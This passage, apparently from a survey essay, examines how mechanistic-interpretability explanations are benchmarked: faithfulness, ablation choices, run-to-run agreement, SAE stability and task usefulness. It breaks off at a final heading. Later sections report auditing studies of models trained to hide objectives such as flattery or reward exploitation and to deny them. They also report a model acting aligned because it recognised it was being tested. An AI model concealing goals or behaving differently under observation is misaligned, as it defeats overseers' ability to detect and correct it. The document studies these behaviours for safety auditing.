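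A completeness test would correct the bias toward leaving out redundant routes. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* uses a version that takes little compute, which removes the whole circuit from the model and measures the damage. But this version can't distinguish {a,c} from {a,b,c}, because removing either takes away c and breaks the output. The benchmark would have to remove smaller sets of components from both the circuit and the model and compare the results, as Wang and colleagues did.

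It could also require methods to report ties. A greedy search that prunes the four-component network can drop d, but then has to choose whether to drop a or b, which are equally dispensable. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) has a checklist for claims about minimal circuits that covers whether the researchers tried several random seeds and explored ties during pruning. If they didn't, the reported circuit may be one of several equally plausible ones. The paper's example IOI explanation meets most of the criteria but fails these two. In the four-component network, following both branches of the tie would reveal {a,c} and {b,c} with little extra computation.

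### The score depends on the ablation

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) measured the faithfulness of the published IOI circuit in several ways. Wang and colleagues had reported 87% faithfulness after replacing whole components with their average activations at specific positions in the text. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead of components, the median rose well above 100%. Scores were lower when they used values from altered prompts instead of averages, and ablating every position lowered them further.

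The score also depended on whether the gaps were averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the gap between the two names on two prompts is 4 and 1 in the full model, and 2 and 3 in the circuit. The average gap is the same in both, so the circuit recovers 100% of it. But the circuit recovers 50% of the gap on the first prompt and 300% on the second, and those percentages average 175%. Wang and colleagues used the first calculation. The second gave substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit, with a few prompts scoring in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average while failing to match it on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues recommend checking the worst case as well as the average.

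The choice of ablation can also change which circuit is correct. In the Tracr model that computes the fraction of "x", an edge runs directly from the input to the attention head that does the averaging. The head uses this edge only for the positions of the letters, which are the same for every input. Replacing the edge's value with one from another input therefore changes nothing, while setting it to zero removes that information, so the edge belongs in the circuit under zero ablation but not under replacement.

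An earlier comparison graded three discovery methods against the zero-ablation circuit, although the methods searched by replacing activations with values from other inputs. All three seemed to miss parts of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for the search and the reference circuit, and scored edges throughout, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly. They conclude that a set of prompts doesn't define a best circuit without a specified ablation and metric.

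Two circuits may also differ because each is correct under a different ablation, whether or not the model has spare routes. MIB fixes the altered prompt for every example, so its scores are comparable with each other, but the ranking of methods might change under another ablation. A change of ablation can reverse the ranking that a single faithfulness metric gives, so *CircuitKIT* (2026) scores each circuit on six measures, including stability and several kinds of faithfulness.

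### Can the score recognise a better circuit?

A benchmark could fix all these choices and still score the wrong circuit higher. Geng and colleagues tested this by comparing pairs of circuits of equal size, so that neither could score higher just by being larger. They measured faithfulness by how closely each circuit reproduced the full model's output probabilities on 100 prompts. They judged which circuit was actually better by a separate measure, $Q$. To compute it, they ran each circuit on 100 new prompts, replaced the signals from outside the circuit with values from other prompts, and counted how often its top answer matched the full model's. For year comparison, they counted valid answers instead. They called a pair misranked if the circuit with the lower $Q$ scored higher on faithfulness.

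They ran four discovery methods 30 times each on four tasks that earlier researchers had analysed by hand, including IOI, and compared the circuits each method returned.

| Discovery method | Misranked pairs | Average loss in $Q$ when misranked |
|---|---|---|
| Edge-level subnetwork probing | 13.2% | 1.96 points |
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 points |

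They attribute this to what they call context distortion. Components inside a circuit still receive input from outside it, and ablation replaces that input with something unusual. One circuit may then score better than another because the replacements disrupt it less, even if it reproduces the model less well.

To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the outside signals to their values in the intact model, without changing either circuit. For each pair, they tried up to 50 sets of signals, looking for one that corrected the ranking on both groups of prompts. They found such a set for 96 of the 100 pairs. For 60 pairs, it was enough to restore a nominal 5% of the groups of outside signals, typically 17 connections.

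Faithfulness usually ranked the pairs correctly, while choosing at random would misrank about half of them. The losses from misranking were small. $Q$ uses 100 prompts with three replacements each, so a loss of 1.1 points is about three answers out of 300, and some of the misrankings are probably sampling noise. The results for zero ablation are more concerning. When Geng and colleagues made variants of the published year-comparison circuit by swapping some of its edges, faithfulness under zero ablation misranked 53.4% of the pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points.

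The bigger difficulty is that $Q$ is itself a faithfulness score. Computing it also involves replacing everything outside the circuit, so it's exposed to the same context distortion. The experiment mainly shows that a faithfulness score based on the model's probabilities can disagree with one based on its top answer. When they disagree, the probabilities may well be the better guide. The three-edge core in GPT-2 small usually picks the right name, possibly by counting names, so a circuit can have a high rate of correct answers while using a very different mechanism from the model's. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's outputs without recovering its mechanism, and say they establish a failure relative to behaviour only.

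Their results on planted circuits add to this doubt. On nine of the ten InterpBench tasks, circuits from EAP-IG had a higher average $Q$ than the planted circuit of the same size, and on the tenth the two were equal. Either these circuits are equally good alternatives or a high $Q$ reflects something other than the planted mechanism. We can't tell which from the study, so $Q$ is a weak basis for concluding that a choice based on faithfulness was wrong.

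The restoration experiment is good evidence that the ranking of two circuits can depend on a few signals from outside them. Geng and colleagues note that these signals may supply information the circuit would never compute itself, so the experiment is weaker evidence that restoring them reveals the better circuit. The search also gets up to 50 attempts per pair, so it may succeed because close rankings are easy to flip. Running it on correctly ranked pairs would show how often it reverses them.

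A stronger standard would test each circuit in a way that its original score did not, for example by measuring completeness. Suppose two circuits are equally faithful, and researchers remove the same component from both circuits and from the model. If only one circuit still matches the model, that is a clear reason to prefer it.

### Measuring explanations in bits

Counting edges makes it hard to compare a circuit with an algorithm or a written explanation. Description length puts them on one scale by asking how many bits it takes to state the explanation and then correct its errors. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) uses this idea to choose between sparse autoencoders, which are tools for splitting a model's activations into features. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, apply it to explanations in general. For a behaviour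 $B$ and an explanation $E$, the total length is

$$L(B) = L(E) + L(B \mid E)$$

The first term measures complexity, and the second measures how much information the explanation loses.

The four-component network shows how redundancy affects this score. Suppose naming a component takes two bits and each "and" or "or" takes one. Then "a and c" and "b and c" take five bits each, and "a or b, and c" takes eight. If the explanation only has to cover the intact network's behaviour, none of the three needs correcting, so the two shorter explanations tie for the best score and the complete one scores worse.

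The order changes if the behaviour includes what happens under every possible ablation. There are 16 combinations of working and ablated components, and "a and c" is wrong about two of them, where b and c work but a doesn't. Specifying which two are wrong takes about 6.9 more bits, for a total of 11.9. The complete explanation is right about all 16 and still takes eight bits, so it now scores better. Description length therefore favours leaving out redundant routes only when the benchmark scores explanations on the intact network alone.

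Gauderis and colleagues look for the least complex explanation whose error stays below a chosen threshold, rather than simply minimising the total. "a and c" is wrong in 2 of the 16 cases (12.5%), so it would win at a threshold of 15% but be excluded at 10%. They also require an explanation to be detailed enough to reconstruct each component it covers, which rules out one that only predicts the output.

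The remaining problem is that the score depends on the choice of language. Gauderis and colleagues accept that complexity depends on the goals, prior knowledge and abilities of whoever is interpreting the model. If a language had a one-bit symbol for "at least one of a and b", the complete explanation would take only four bits and would score best even on the intact network. To avoid this dependence, they propose measuring complexity from the structure of the model's own parts, which a computer can do without a human judge. A benchmark that used this score would have to fix those parts in advance, because dividing the model differently could change which explanation is shortest.

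## Scoring by agreement between runs and analysts

A circuit can get a high faithfulness score even if the method that found it returns a very different circuit on the next run. Some researchers consider this a defect and want benchmarks to reward agreement.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that agreement between runs matters for sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features. Researchers put a lot of effort into working out what a feature means, and they have to start again if it disappears when they retrain the autoencoder. Agreement also matters when outsiders can't check an explanation because the data are private. A feature that keeps appearing in independent runs is less likely to be an accident of one run. Mahale gives a legal reason for wanting analysts to agree. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the system's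 general logic, and a circuit is poor evidence of that logic if a second analyst with the same model and tools would report something incompatible.

Agreement between runs and analysts is a sign of correctness only if there is one correct answer and mistakes vary from run to run. The four-component network has two correct answers, the minimal sufficient sets {a,c} and {b,c}, and three hypothetical methods illustrate how scoring by agreement works in that case.

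| What the method returns | Average overlap between runs | Returned circuits that are right | Right circuits found |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a,c} every time | 1 | All | 1 of 2 |
| {a,c} or {b,c}, with equal chances | 2/3 | All | 2 of 2 |
| {a,d} every time | 1 | None | 0 of 2 |

Two runs that return {a,c} and {b,c} have an overlap of 1/3, because they share one of three components. Half of all pairs of runs differ in this way and the other half match exactly, so the average overlap is 2/3. The method that finds both correct circuits therefore ranks last, below one that always returns the incorrect circuit {a,d}. A benchmark could exclude {a,d} by testing each circuit first, but a method that never finds {b,c} would still score higher than one that finds both correct circuits.

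The methods in the top two rows could be the same algorithm with different tie-breaking, since a version that breaks the tie between a and b alphabetically always returns {a,c}. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found a real case of this. They trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs, then compared the top ten attention heads in an ordinary model and in one with 75% of its weights set to zero. The overlap was 0.666 when they broke ties by head number and about 0.028 when they broke them at random, although the circuits and scores were the same in both cases. They compared two models, but fixed tie-breaking can inflate agreement between two runs in the same way.

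### Running one method on new prompts

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* examines how much disagreement comes from the sample of prompts. For the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small, it measures the exact effect of replacing each edge on each prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts is often about half its mean. Estimates from edge attribution patching (EAP) are noisier, with a standard deviation that often exceeds the mean.

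Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. If an edge's standard deviation equals its mean, its average over 100 prompts still has a standard error of 10% of that mean, which is enough to move edges near the cut-off in or out of the circuit.

To see the effect on whole circuits, the study reran discovery on 100 bootstrap samples, which draw prompts from the original dataset with replacement. Across three models and three tasks, the circuits had an average overlap of 0.561. The overlap was 0.790 with newly generated prompts and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts. I would have expected bootstrap samples to give the highest overlap, since any two of them have many prompts in common. The low overlap may be partly because a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the original prompts and repeats some of them to reach full size.

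Many of these circuits also fail to reproduce the model's answers. The bootstrap circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of prompts on average. Across different discovery settings for IOI in a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and differed from the model on at least 69% of prompts. Since few of these circuits are correct, we can't infer much from their low overlap about how many correct explanations exist.

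One hint that more than one circuit is correct comes from GPT-2 small, where the overlaps between bootstrap circuits sometimes form separate clusters instead of spreading around one value. A method that moves between a few distinct circuits would produce this pattern. In the four-component network, for example, every overlap would be either 1 or 1/3.

The study recommends that researchers report the average overlap and the variation in error whenever they publish a circuit. It also suggests that methods could return a probability distribution over circuits. This would resolve the conflict in the four-component network, because a method could assign probability one half to each of {a,c} and {b,c} every time.

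### Analysts who choose different settings

Mahale's study of disagreement between analysts covers only one task, IOI, in one model, GPT-2 small, but it is unusually thorough. It varies seven choices: the discovery method's objective, the kind of ablation, the altered prompts, the measure of behaviour, the threshold that determines circuit size, the wording of the prompts, and the random sample of prompts. Every option comes from a published implementation, and Mahale fixed the analysis plan before the main run. The final grid had 15,840 combinations of settings, of which 7,561 produced a circuit.

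A fixed computer program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator. The statement says whether the circuit lies mainly in early, middle or late layers, and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed. The flip rate is the probability that two randomly chosen combinations of settings lead to different statements. If $N$ combinations produce a statement and $n_c$ of them produce statement $c$, the flip rate is

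$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

If six of ten analysts file one statement and four file another, $F$ is 1 − (30 + 12)/90, or 53%.

Mahale also proposes a rule for when a regulator should accept such evidence. For a tolerance $\alpha$, the most common statement must account for at least $1-\alpha$ of the combinations, so a tolerance of 20% would require at least 80% of defensible analyses to agree. The rule is practical because the regulator doesn't have to decide which settings are correct.

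The IOI statements fail this rule by a wide margin. The flip rate was 73.2%, and the most common statement, that the behaviour is in early layers and the circuit is distributed, accounted for only 41.1% of the combinations. The second most common, that the behaviour is in late layers and the circuit is sparse, accounted for 28.5%. Standardising the measure of behaviour lowered the flip rate more than standardising any other choice, but it was still 59.4%. Standardising the sample of prompts lowered it by less than 0.1 percentage points.

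### How much of this is circuit size?

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes. A third of Mahale's circuits have 10 edges, and more than a quarter have 10,000. A 10-edge circuit inside a 10,000-edge circuit has an overlap of 0.1%, even though the two don't conflict. I calculated from Mahale's counts for each size that the median overlap would be only 5% even if every larger circuit contained every smaller one and all circuits of the same size were identical. The actual median of 4% is therefore almost no evidence that the circuits use different parts of the model.

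The flip rate is better evidence because Mahale also calculated it without the effect of size, by removing size from the statement and comparing only circuits of equal size. The statements still differed in 27.1% of pairs, compared with 38.2% for random circuits, so the discovered circuits carry some information about where the behaviour is.

This 27.1% averages two very different groups. Pairs of circuits with 5,000 edges or more always led to the same statement, and they make up about 40% of the equal-sized pairs. Among smaller circuits, the flip rate was about 45%. The agreement between large circuits isn't reassuring, because random circuits with 1,000 edges or more also always led to a single statement. These random circuits touch every component in the model, so the program describes them all the same way.

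Another problem is that the rule for including circuits skewed the study towards one measure of behaviour. The rule rejected 52.3% of the combinations because no circuit met the threshold. The rejection rate was 77.9% for sufficiency, which tests how well a circuit works alone, but only 0.3% for comprehensiveness, which tests how much damage removing it does. As a result, comprehensiveness accounts for 52% of the circuits in the study instead of the planned 25%.

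A circuit can easily pass a removal test without being able to do the task, as {c} does in the four-component network. This probably happened in Mahale's study, where the smallest circuits were right on only 51% of prompts, about as often as guessing between the two names would be. If one analyst returns {c} and another returns {a,c}, their disagreement doesn't show that the question has two right answers.

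### Are the differing circuits interchangeable?

Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits for a copying task differed in their edges but did the same job. If this were also true of the IOI circuits, the flip rate would mostly reflect which of several equivalent circuits an analyst happened to find. Mahale tested this by checking whether pairs of circuits get the same prompts right. They agreed on 60% of prompts, which is about what chance would produce. The usual way to correct for chance is Cohen's kappa:

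$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement, and $p_e$ is the rate expected if the two circuits' errors were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance rate. It was 0.015 for the IOI circuits, and Mahale concluded that the circuits are not interchangeable.

However, the copying circuits also have low kappas. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples, but kappa was close to zero for circuits from the same word-frequency band and between 0.15 and 0.27 for circuits from different bands. Accurate circuits can have high agreement and low kappa. Two circuits that are each right on 90% of prompts will agree on 82% of them by chance, and a kappa of zero means only that their errors overlap as often as chance predicts. So kappa can't justify calling one set of circuits interchangeable and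 the other not.

The better evidence is that the copying circuits work. In the four larger models, each circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested circuits on a different sample of prompts from the same band, accuracy was 99.0% to 101.7% of what it had been on the circuits' own sample. Many of the IOI circuits don't work, so those circuits can't be interchangeable with the ones that do.

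The studies also varied different things. In their main experiment, Bayat Makou and colleagues used one discovery method, one kind of ablation and one threshold for each model, so only the words in the prompts changed. Mahale also changed the ablation and the measure of behaviour, which can change which circuit is correct. Both results could therefore be right, because a method with fixed settings may return different circuits from one acceptable set, while different settings change which circuits are acceptable. A loose inclusion rule also adds circuits that aren't acceptable under any of the settings.

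Mahale's data could help test this explanation. The largest circuits were right on about 95% of prompts and agreed on 92%, much like the copying circuits. Researchers could keep only the IOI circuits that do the task on their own, group them by settings, and check whether the edges that two circuits don't share can replace each other.

Even if the circuits are interchangeable, a regulator would still receive conflicting statements. One solution is for each statement to cover the alternatives. In the four-component network, "a and c" conflicts with "b and c", but every analyst who had found both circuits could file "c, and either a or b".

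### Agreement that has little to do with the task

A method's runs can also agree because it returns much the same circuit for everything. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measures this for six tasks and five models. It extracts a circuit for each prompt, consisting of the top-scoring 10% of units. The task's circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of these prompt circuits. Consistency is the average share of each prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit.

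The study also measures specificity by ablating circuits and recording how much accuracy the model loses. The specificity gap for a task is the loss on that task when its own circuit is ablated, minus the average loss on that task when the circuits for the other tasks are ablated. If ablating the IOI circuit lowers IOI accuracy by 60 points, and ablating the other circuits lowers it by 59 points on average, the gap is 1 point.

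| Units in the circuit | Median consistency | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

These results are for EAP-IG, and a second method, relevance patching, gave a similar contrast. A benchmark that measured only consistency would give much higher scores to the circuits in the top row, even though they show almost nothing about how the model does one task rather than another.

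The study also found that the two methods' circuits of heads and MLP blocks for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Much of what EAP-IG reproduces therefore seems to come from biases in the method or from parts of the model that every task requires. For example, MLP blocks make up over 90% of its circuits in the two Gemma models. A benchmark could correct for this by comparing a method's agreement on one task with its agreement across unrelated tasks.

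Researchers who score methods by agreement should also compare that agreement with chance. When Sheng and Fu extracted circuits twice from the same model, the top ten groups of connections had an overlap of 0.78 to 0.80. In their 75% sparse model, random selections of the same size had nearly as much overlap (0.75 to 0.77), apparently because there were few groups to choose from. Sheng and Fu recommend reporting the random baseline and the tie-breaking rule along with any overlap.

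### Features that depend on the random seed

Researchers have debated reproducibility for longer with sparse autoencoders than with these circuit scores, and they have developed more precise measures of it. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary, which is a long list of directions called features, and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them. Training starts from random weights determined by a number called the seed.

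In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed between training runs and got substantially different dictionaries. For an autoencoder with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They concluded that a dictionary is one useful way to break down the activations, and that we shouldn't treat it as a complete list of the features the model uses.

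Song and colleagues think this is too pessimistic. Their consistency score, PW-MCC, pairs each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other so that the average similarity is as high as possible. For dictionaries $A$ and $A'$ with $n$ features each,

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A, A') = \frac{1}{n} \max_{M} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} \frac{|\langle a_i, a'_j \rangle|}{\lVert a_i \rVert \, \lVert a'_j \rVert}$$

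where $M$ is a one-to-one pairing. Each term is 1 if two features point along the same line and 0 if they are at right angles. TopK autoencoders, which allow only a fixed number of features to be active at once, scored about 0.80 on activations from a language model. They scored about 0.97 on artificial data made from 16 known features. In that experiment, PW-MCC rose along with the similarity between the learned features and the known ones, so Song and colleagues propose it as a substitute when the true features are unknown.

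But the artificial data had a single true dictionary by construction, the case in which agreement should track correctness. Song and colleagues use a theorem about sparse combinations to argue that dictionaries for real data can be unique too. The theorem assumes that at most $k$ of $n$ features are active at once, that no two different such combinations add up to the same activation, that the data are varied enough, and that the autoencoder reconstructs them perfectly. The dictionary is then unique except for the order and scale of its features.

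The theorem's definition of "varied enough" requires a special set of $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ examples, which is about 940,000 for the artificial data. Song and colleagues got a high score with only 50,000, so fewer may be enough in practice. But the theorem doesn't guarantee a unique dictionary for a language model, because 16,384 features with 64 active at once would require more than $10^{360}$ examples, and real autoencoders don't reconstruct activations perfectly.

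The two studies also differ on which design is more consistent. Song and colleagues favour TopK, while Paulo and Belrose found TopK more dependent on the seed than an older design, even at the same sparsity. The studies measure similarity differently, and PW-MCC gives partial credit for imperfect matches. This could explain the gap between the reported figures of 0.80 and 30%, but it doesn't obviously explain why the ranking reverses.

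### Different features, same space

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 to see which features change between runs. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but many features reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none.

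Removing stable features did much more damage than removing unstable ones, both to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features. They removed more to make the comparison fair, because unstable features were active less than half as often. Automatically written descriptions of unstable features were also more likely to mention superficial patterns, such as a fragment of a word.

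Some of the instability may come from different descriptions of the same thing. One person can give positions on a map using north and east, and another using northeast and northwest. Both can describe every position, but PW-MCC for the two sets of directions is only 0.71. In four dimensions, two sets of directions can be equally good even though each direction in one has a similarity of only 0.5 to every direction in the other, so the 0.7 cut-off would count none of the features as reappearing.

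Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that this happens in practice. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable features in one autoencoder worked almost as well on another, so these features come from a similar region each time. They also report that the space spanned by one run's unstable features closely approximates the space spanned by another's. This result should be compared with a random baseline, because the unstable features effectively fill about 60% of the available dimensions and a random space of that size would already capture about 60% of the variance.

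If this account is right, a benchmark should compare the spaces that groups of features span as well as the individual features. Otherwise it will penalise a method for describing the same space with different directions. Some disagreement will remain, which Gerasimov and colleagues also tried to reduce directly. They pooled features from many runs, built new autoencoders from those that reappeared most often, and trained them briefly. The new autoencoders agreed more with one another and reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary ones. But further training also moved some features towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction. A benchmark that rewarded agreement alone would penalise methods for using them.

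## Scoring by usefulness on a task

A benchmark can also give someone an explanation and score how well they use it to do a task. The task might be to find a behaviour that researchers trained into a model, to predict the model's answers to new questions, or to change what the model does. The right answer is a fact about the model's behaviour, so the benchmark's makers can check it without knowing which circuit is correct.

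For example, a benchmark might have people predict whether the four-component network still works after someone disables d. A person who knows only the circuit {a,c} will correctly say yes, and so will a person who knows only {b,c}, so both get full marks.

### Finding a hidden behaviour

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a hidden behaviour into a model and another group tries to find it. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in its reward. Three of the four human teams found the objective. But people can't replay a game once they know the answer, so comparing many tools this way takes a lot of work.

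Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI agent. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They made four versions for each behaviour, 56 models in total. Half of the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods.

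The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, can chat with a model and use one other tool. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens, then submits ten guesses. It succeeds if a language model judges that any of the ten describes the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

Some of the tools are black-box, which means they use only the model's inputs and outputs. With prefilling, the agent writes the start of the model's reply. With user sampling, the model writes the user's next message. With text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. These three also come in scaffolded versions, in which a second language model writes many varied prompts and returns all the results. White-box tools read or change the model's activations.

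| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and one unscaffolded sampling tool | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

Steering towards honesty, a white-box tool, did harm because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. The other white-box tools did better, but none matched the scaffolded black-box tools. On the models easiest to audit, the five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the more robust training against confession, they lowered it by almost 4 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

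AuditBench accepts any method of reaching the right guess, but its answer key has only one entry per model. Llama 3.3 already had quirks before this training, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may report one of those instead. A true discovery would then count as a failure, just as {b,c} does when a benchmark's key contains only {a,c}. The scoring can also be too lenient, because an agent can get full marks with one right guess out of ten.

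### Predicting what a model will do

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) score predictions instead. They trained 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, to answer yes or no according to hidden rules. Each input lists ten fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower, and each rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of them. For example, a rule might be to buy the car if it is red and has more than 200 horsepower.

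An agent sees the model's answers to ten inputs and one tool's output for the same inputs. GPT-5.1 uses these to state a rule, and GPT-4.1 applies the rule to predict the model's answers to 90 other inputs. The score is the share of answers GPT-4.1 predicts correctly.

Zhong and colleagues also trained a third of the models to state the true rule, a third to state a false rule about unrelated fields, and a third to give no explanation. This lets the benchmark separate what a tool reveals from what someone could have learned by asking the model.

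| Information besides the ten answers | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| None, but many decision trees vote | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

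Asking the model is the most useful method when the model explains itself truthfully. Otherwise, the most useful methods are gradients, which estimate how much each field affects the answer, and relevance patching, a related method. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing don't help.

To find the reason, Zhong and colleagues examined importance scores derived from each tool's output. Whether a field was part of the hidden rule explained about 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but at most about 2% for the sparse autoencoder tools and for the logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into words. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which field was being scored. It seems that relevance patching shows how the model uses the input, while the logit lens shows what the input is about.

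Ten answers are usually consistent with many possible rules. The baseline in the bottom row of the table samples decision trees that fit all ten and lets them vote on each new input, so it predicts from a large part of the acceptable set instead of choosing one member. It beat the language models that worked from one stated rule and the same ten answers by 2 to 3.5 points. Some of this lead must come from knowing in advance that the rule is a decision tree, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of keeping several explanations. But it does show that a method can get a higher prediction score by keeping them.

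### Predicting the effect of an edit

Benchmarks built on planted rules have clear answers, but most behaviours that people want to explain arise naturally. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) therefore built a test from such behaviours in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. In one example, the language model Gemma-3-27B read a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it said that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the real range is 2 to 11. When an AI investigator renamed the parameters to a and b, the model made this mistake in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had misled it.

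Their pipeline, CHIVE, finds behaviours like this in ordinary conversations and edits the prompt in several ways to see what causes them. For each edit, the benchmark includes a claim that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. It labels the claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the conversation and estimates the probability that the claim is true, either alone or with a tool that reads the model's activations.

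None of the three tools tested, a sparse autoencoder and two that describe activations in words, helped the predictor. Across different settings on 1,294 claims about Gemma, adding a tool changed the predictor's AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, and no change was statistically distinguishable from zero. Two other predictor models gave similar results. The tools' outputs usually included both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not a causal link between them. For one of the tools that use words, the output included a causal link for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit did change the behaviour.

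This is good evidence against these three tools for this purpose, but it is little evidence about circuits. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues excluded methods that change activations, such as activation patching and ablation, because using them would come close to running the experiment that the predictor is supposed to predict.

The test could also miss redundant causes. Suppose either of two phrases in a prompt is enough to produce a behaviour, like a and b in the four-component network. Removing either phrase alone changes nothing, so the benchmark would label both claims false even though the model responds to both phrases. Removing both would reveal the redundancy, but the main dataset leaves out edits that change several things at once, because they make it unclear which change mattered. Leaving them out is reasonable for a behaviour with one cause.

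### The case for judging by usefulness

Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explain why Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and made them better at reconstructing activations. But it couldn't tell what a smaller reconstruction error meant, or how small the error had to be before the autoencoders' features were useful. It learned more from testing the features on tasks. For instance, the team expected a classifier built from a few features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this mostly turned out to be false.

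*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) scored over 200 sparse autoencoders on eight measures and found a similar gap. Matryoshka autoencoders were slightly worse than other designs on the usual measures of reconstruction and sparsity, but substantially better at keeping different concepts in separate features. Scoring only reconstruction would therefore have ranked them too low.

Scoring by usefulness also gives credit to partial explanations. In Anthropic's pre-release tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour, partly because it recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with this recognition, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. They needed only one direction that worked, whether or not others would have worked too.

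Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in the same direction. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team now focuses more on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to catch misbehaviour by reading their outputs. Black-box tools did best in AuditBench's tests on versions of Llama 3.3, but their lead could shrink on models that reveal less in their outputs.

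Critics worry that task scores will crowd out understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, argues that when interpretability has to compete with black-box methods, only the work that beats them survives, and that work may not explain anything. A commenter on the DeepMind post doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Nanda and colleagues agree that some researchers should pursue open-ended questions, but reply that a task can be about understanding, since any explanation worth having should make a prediction that could turn out wrong.

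That reply seems right to me, but it makes the score depend heavily on which predictions the benchmark includes. Nanda and colleagues themselves warn against optimising too hard for a task. A lie detector that only detects a model's explicit plans to lie could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss real deception.

### A tool can help without being right

The three best tools in AuditBench don't explain the model's internals. One hidden behaviour is to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. When scaffolded user sampling made models with this behaviour write messages as the user, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The invented messages revealed enough about the training data for an auditor to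 identify the behaviour, but they didn't show which components produce it.

White-box tools can help in the same way. In one of the models that criticise AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder showed features related to regulation and government. The agent then asked about AI policy and found the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1 of 16 with chat alone. The features only had to suggest a topic, so they could help without accurately describing how the model forms its answers.

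Removal tasks share this weakness. Removing {c,d} stops the four-component network, so {c,d} would get a full score even though it isn't a sufficient circuit. A high task score is therefore evidence that an explanation is useful for that task, but only weak evidence that it is correct.

### Separating the tool from its user

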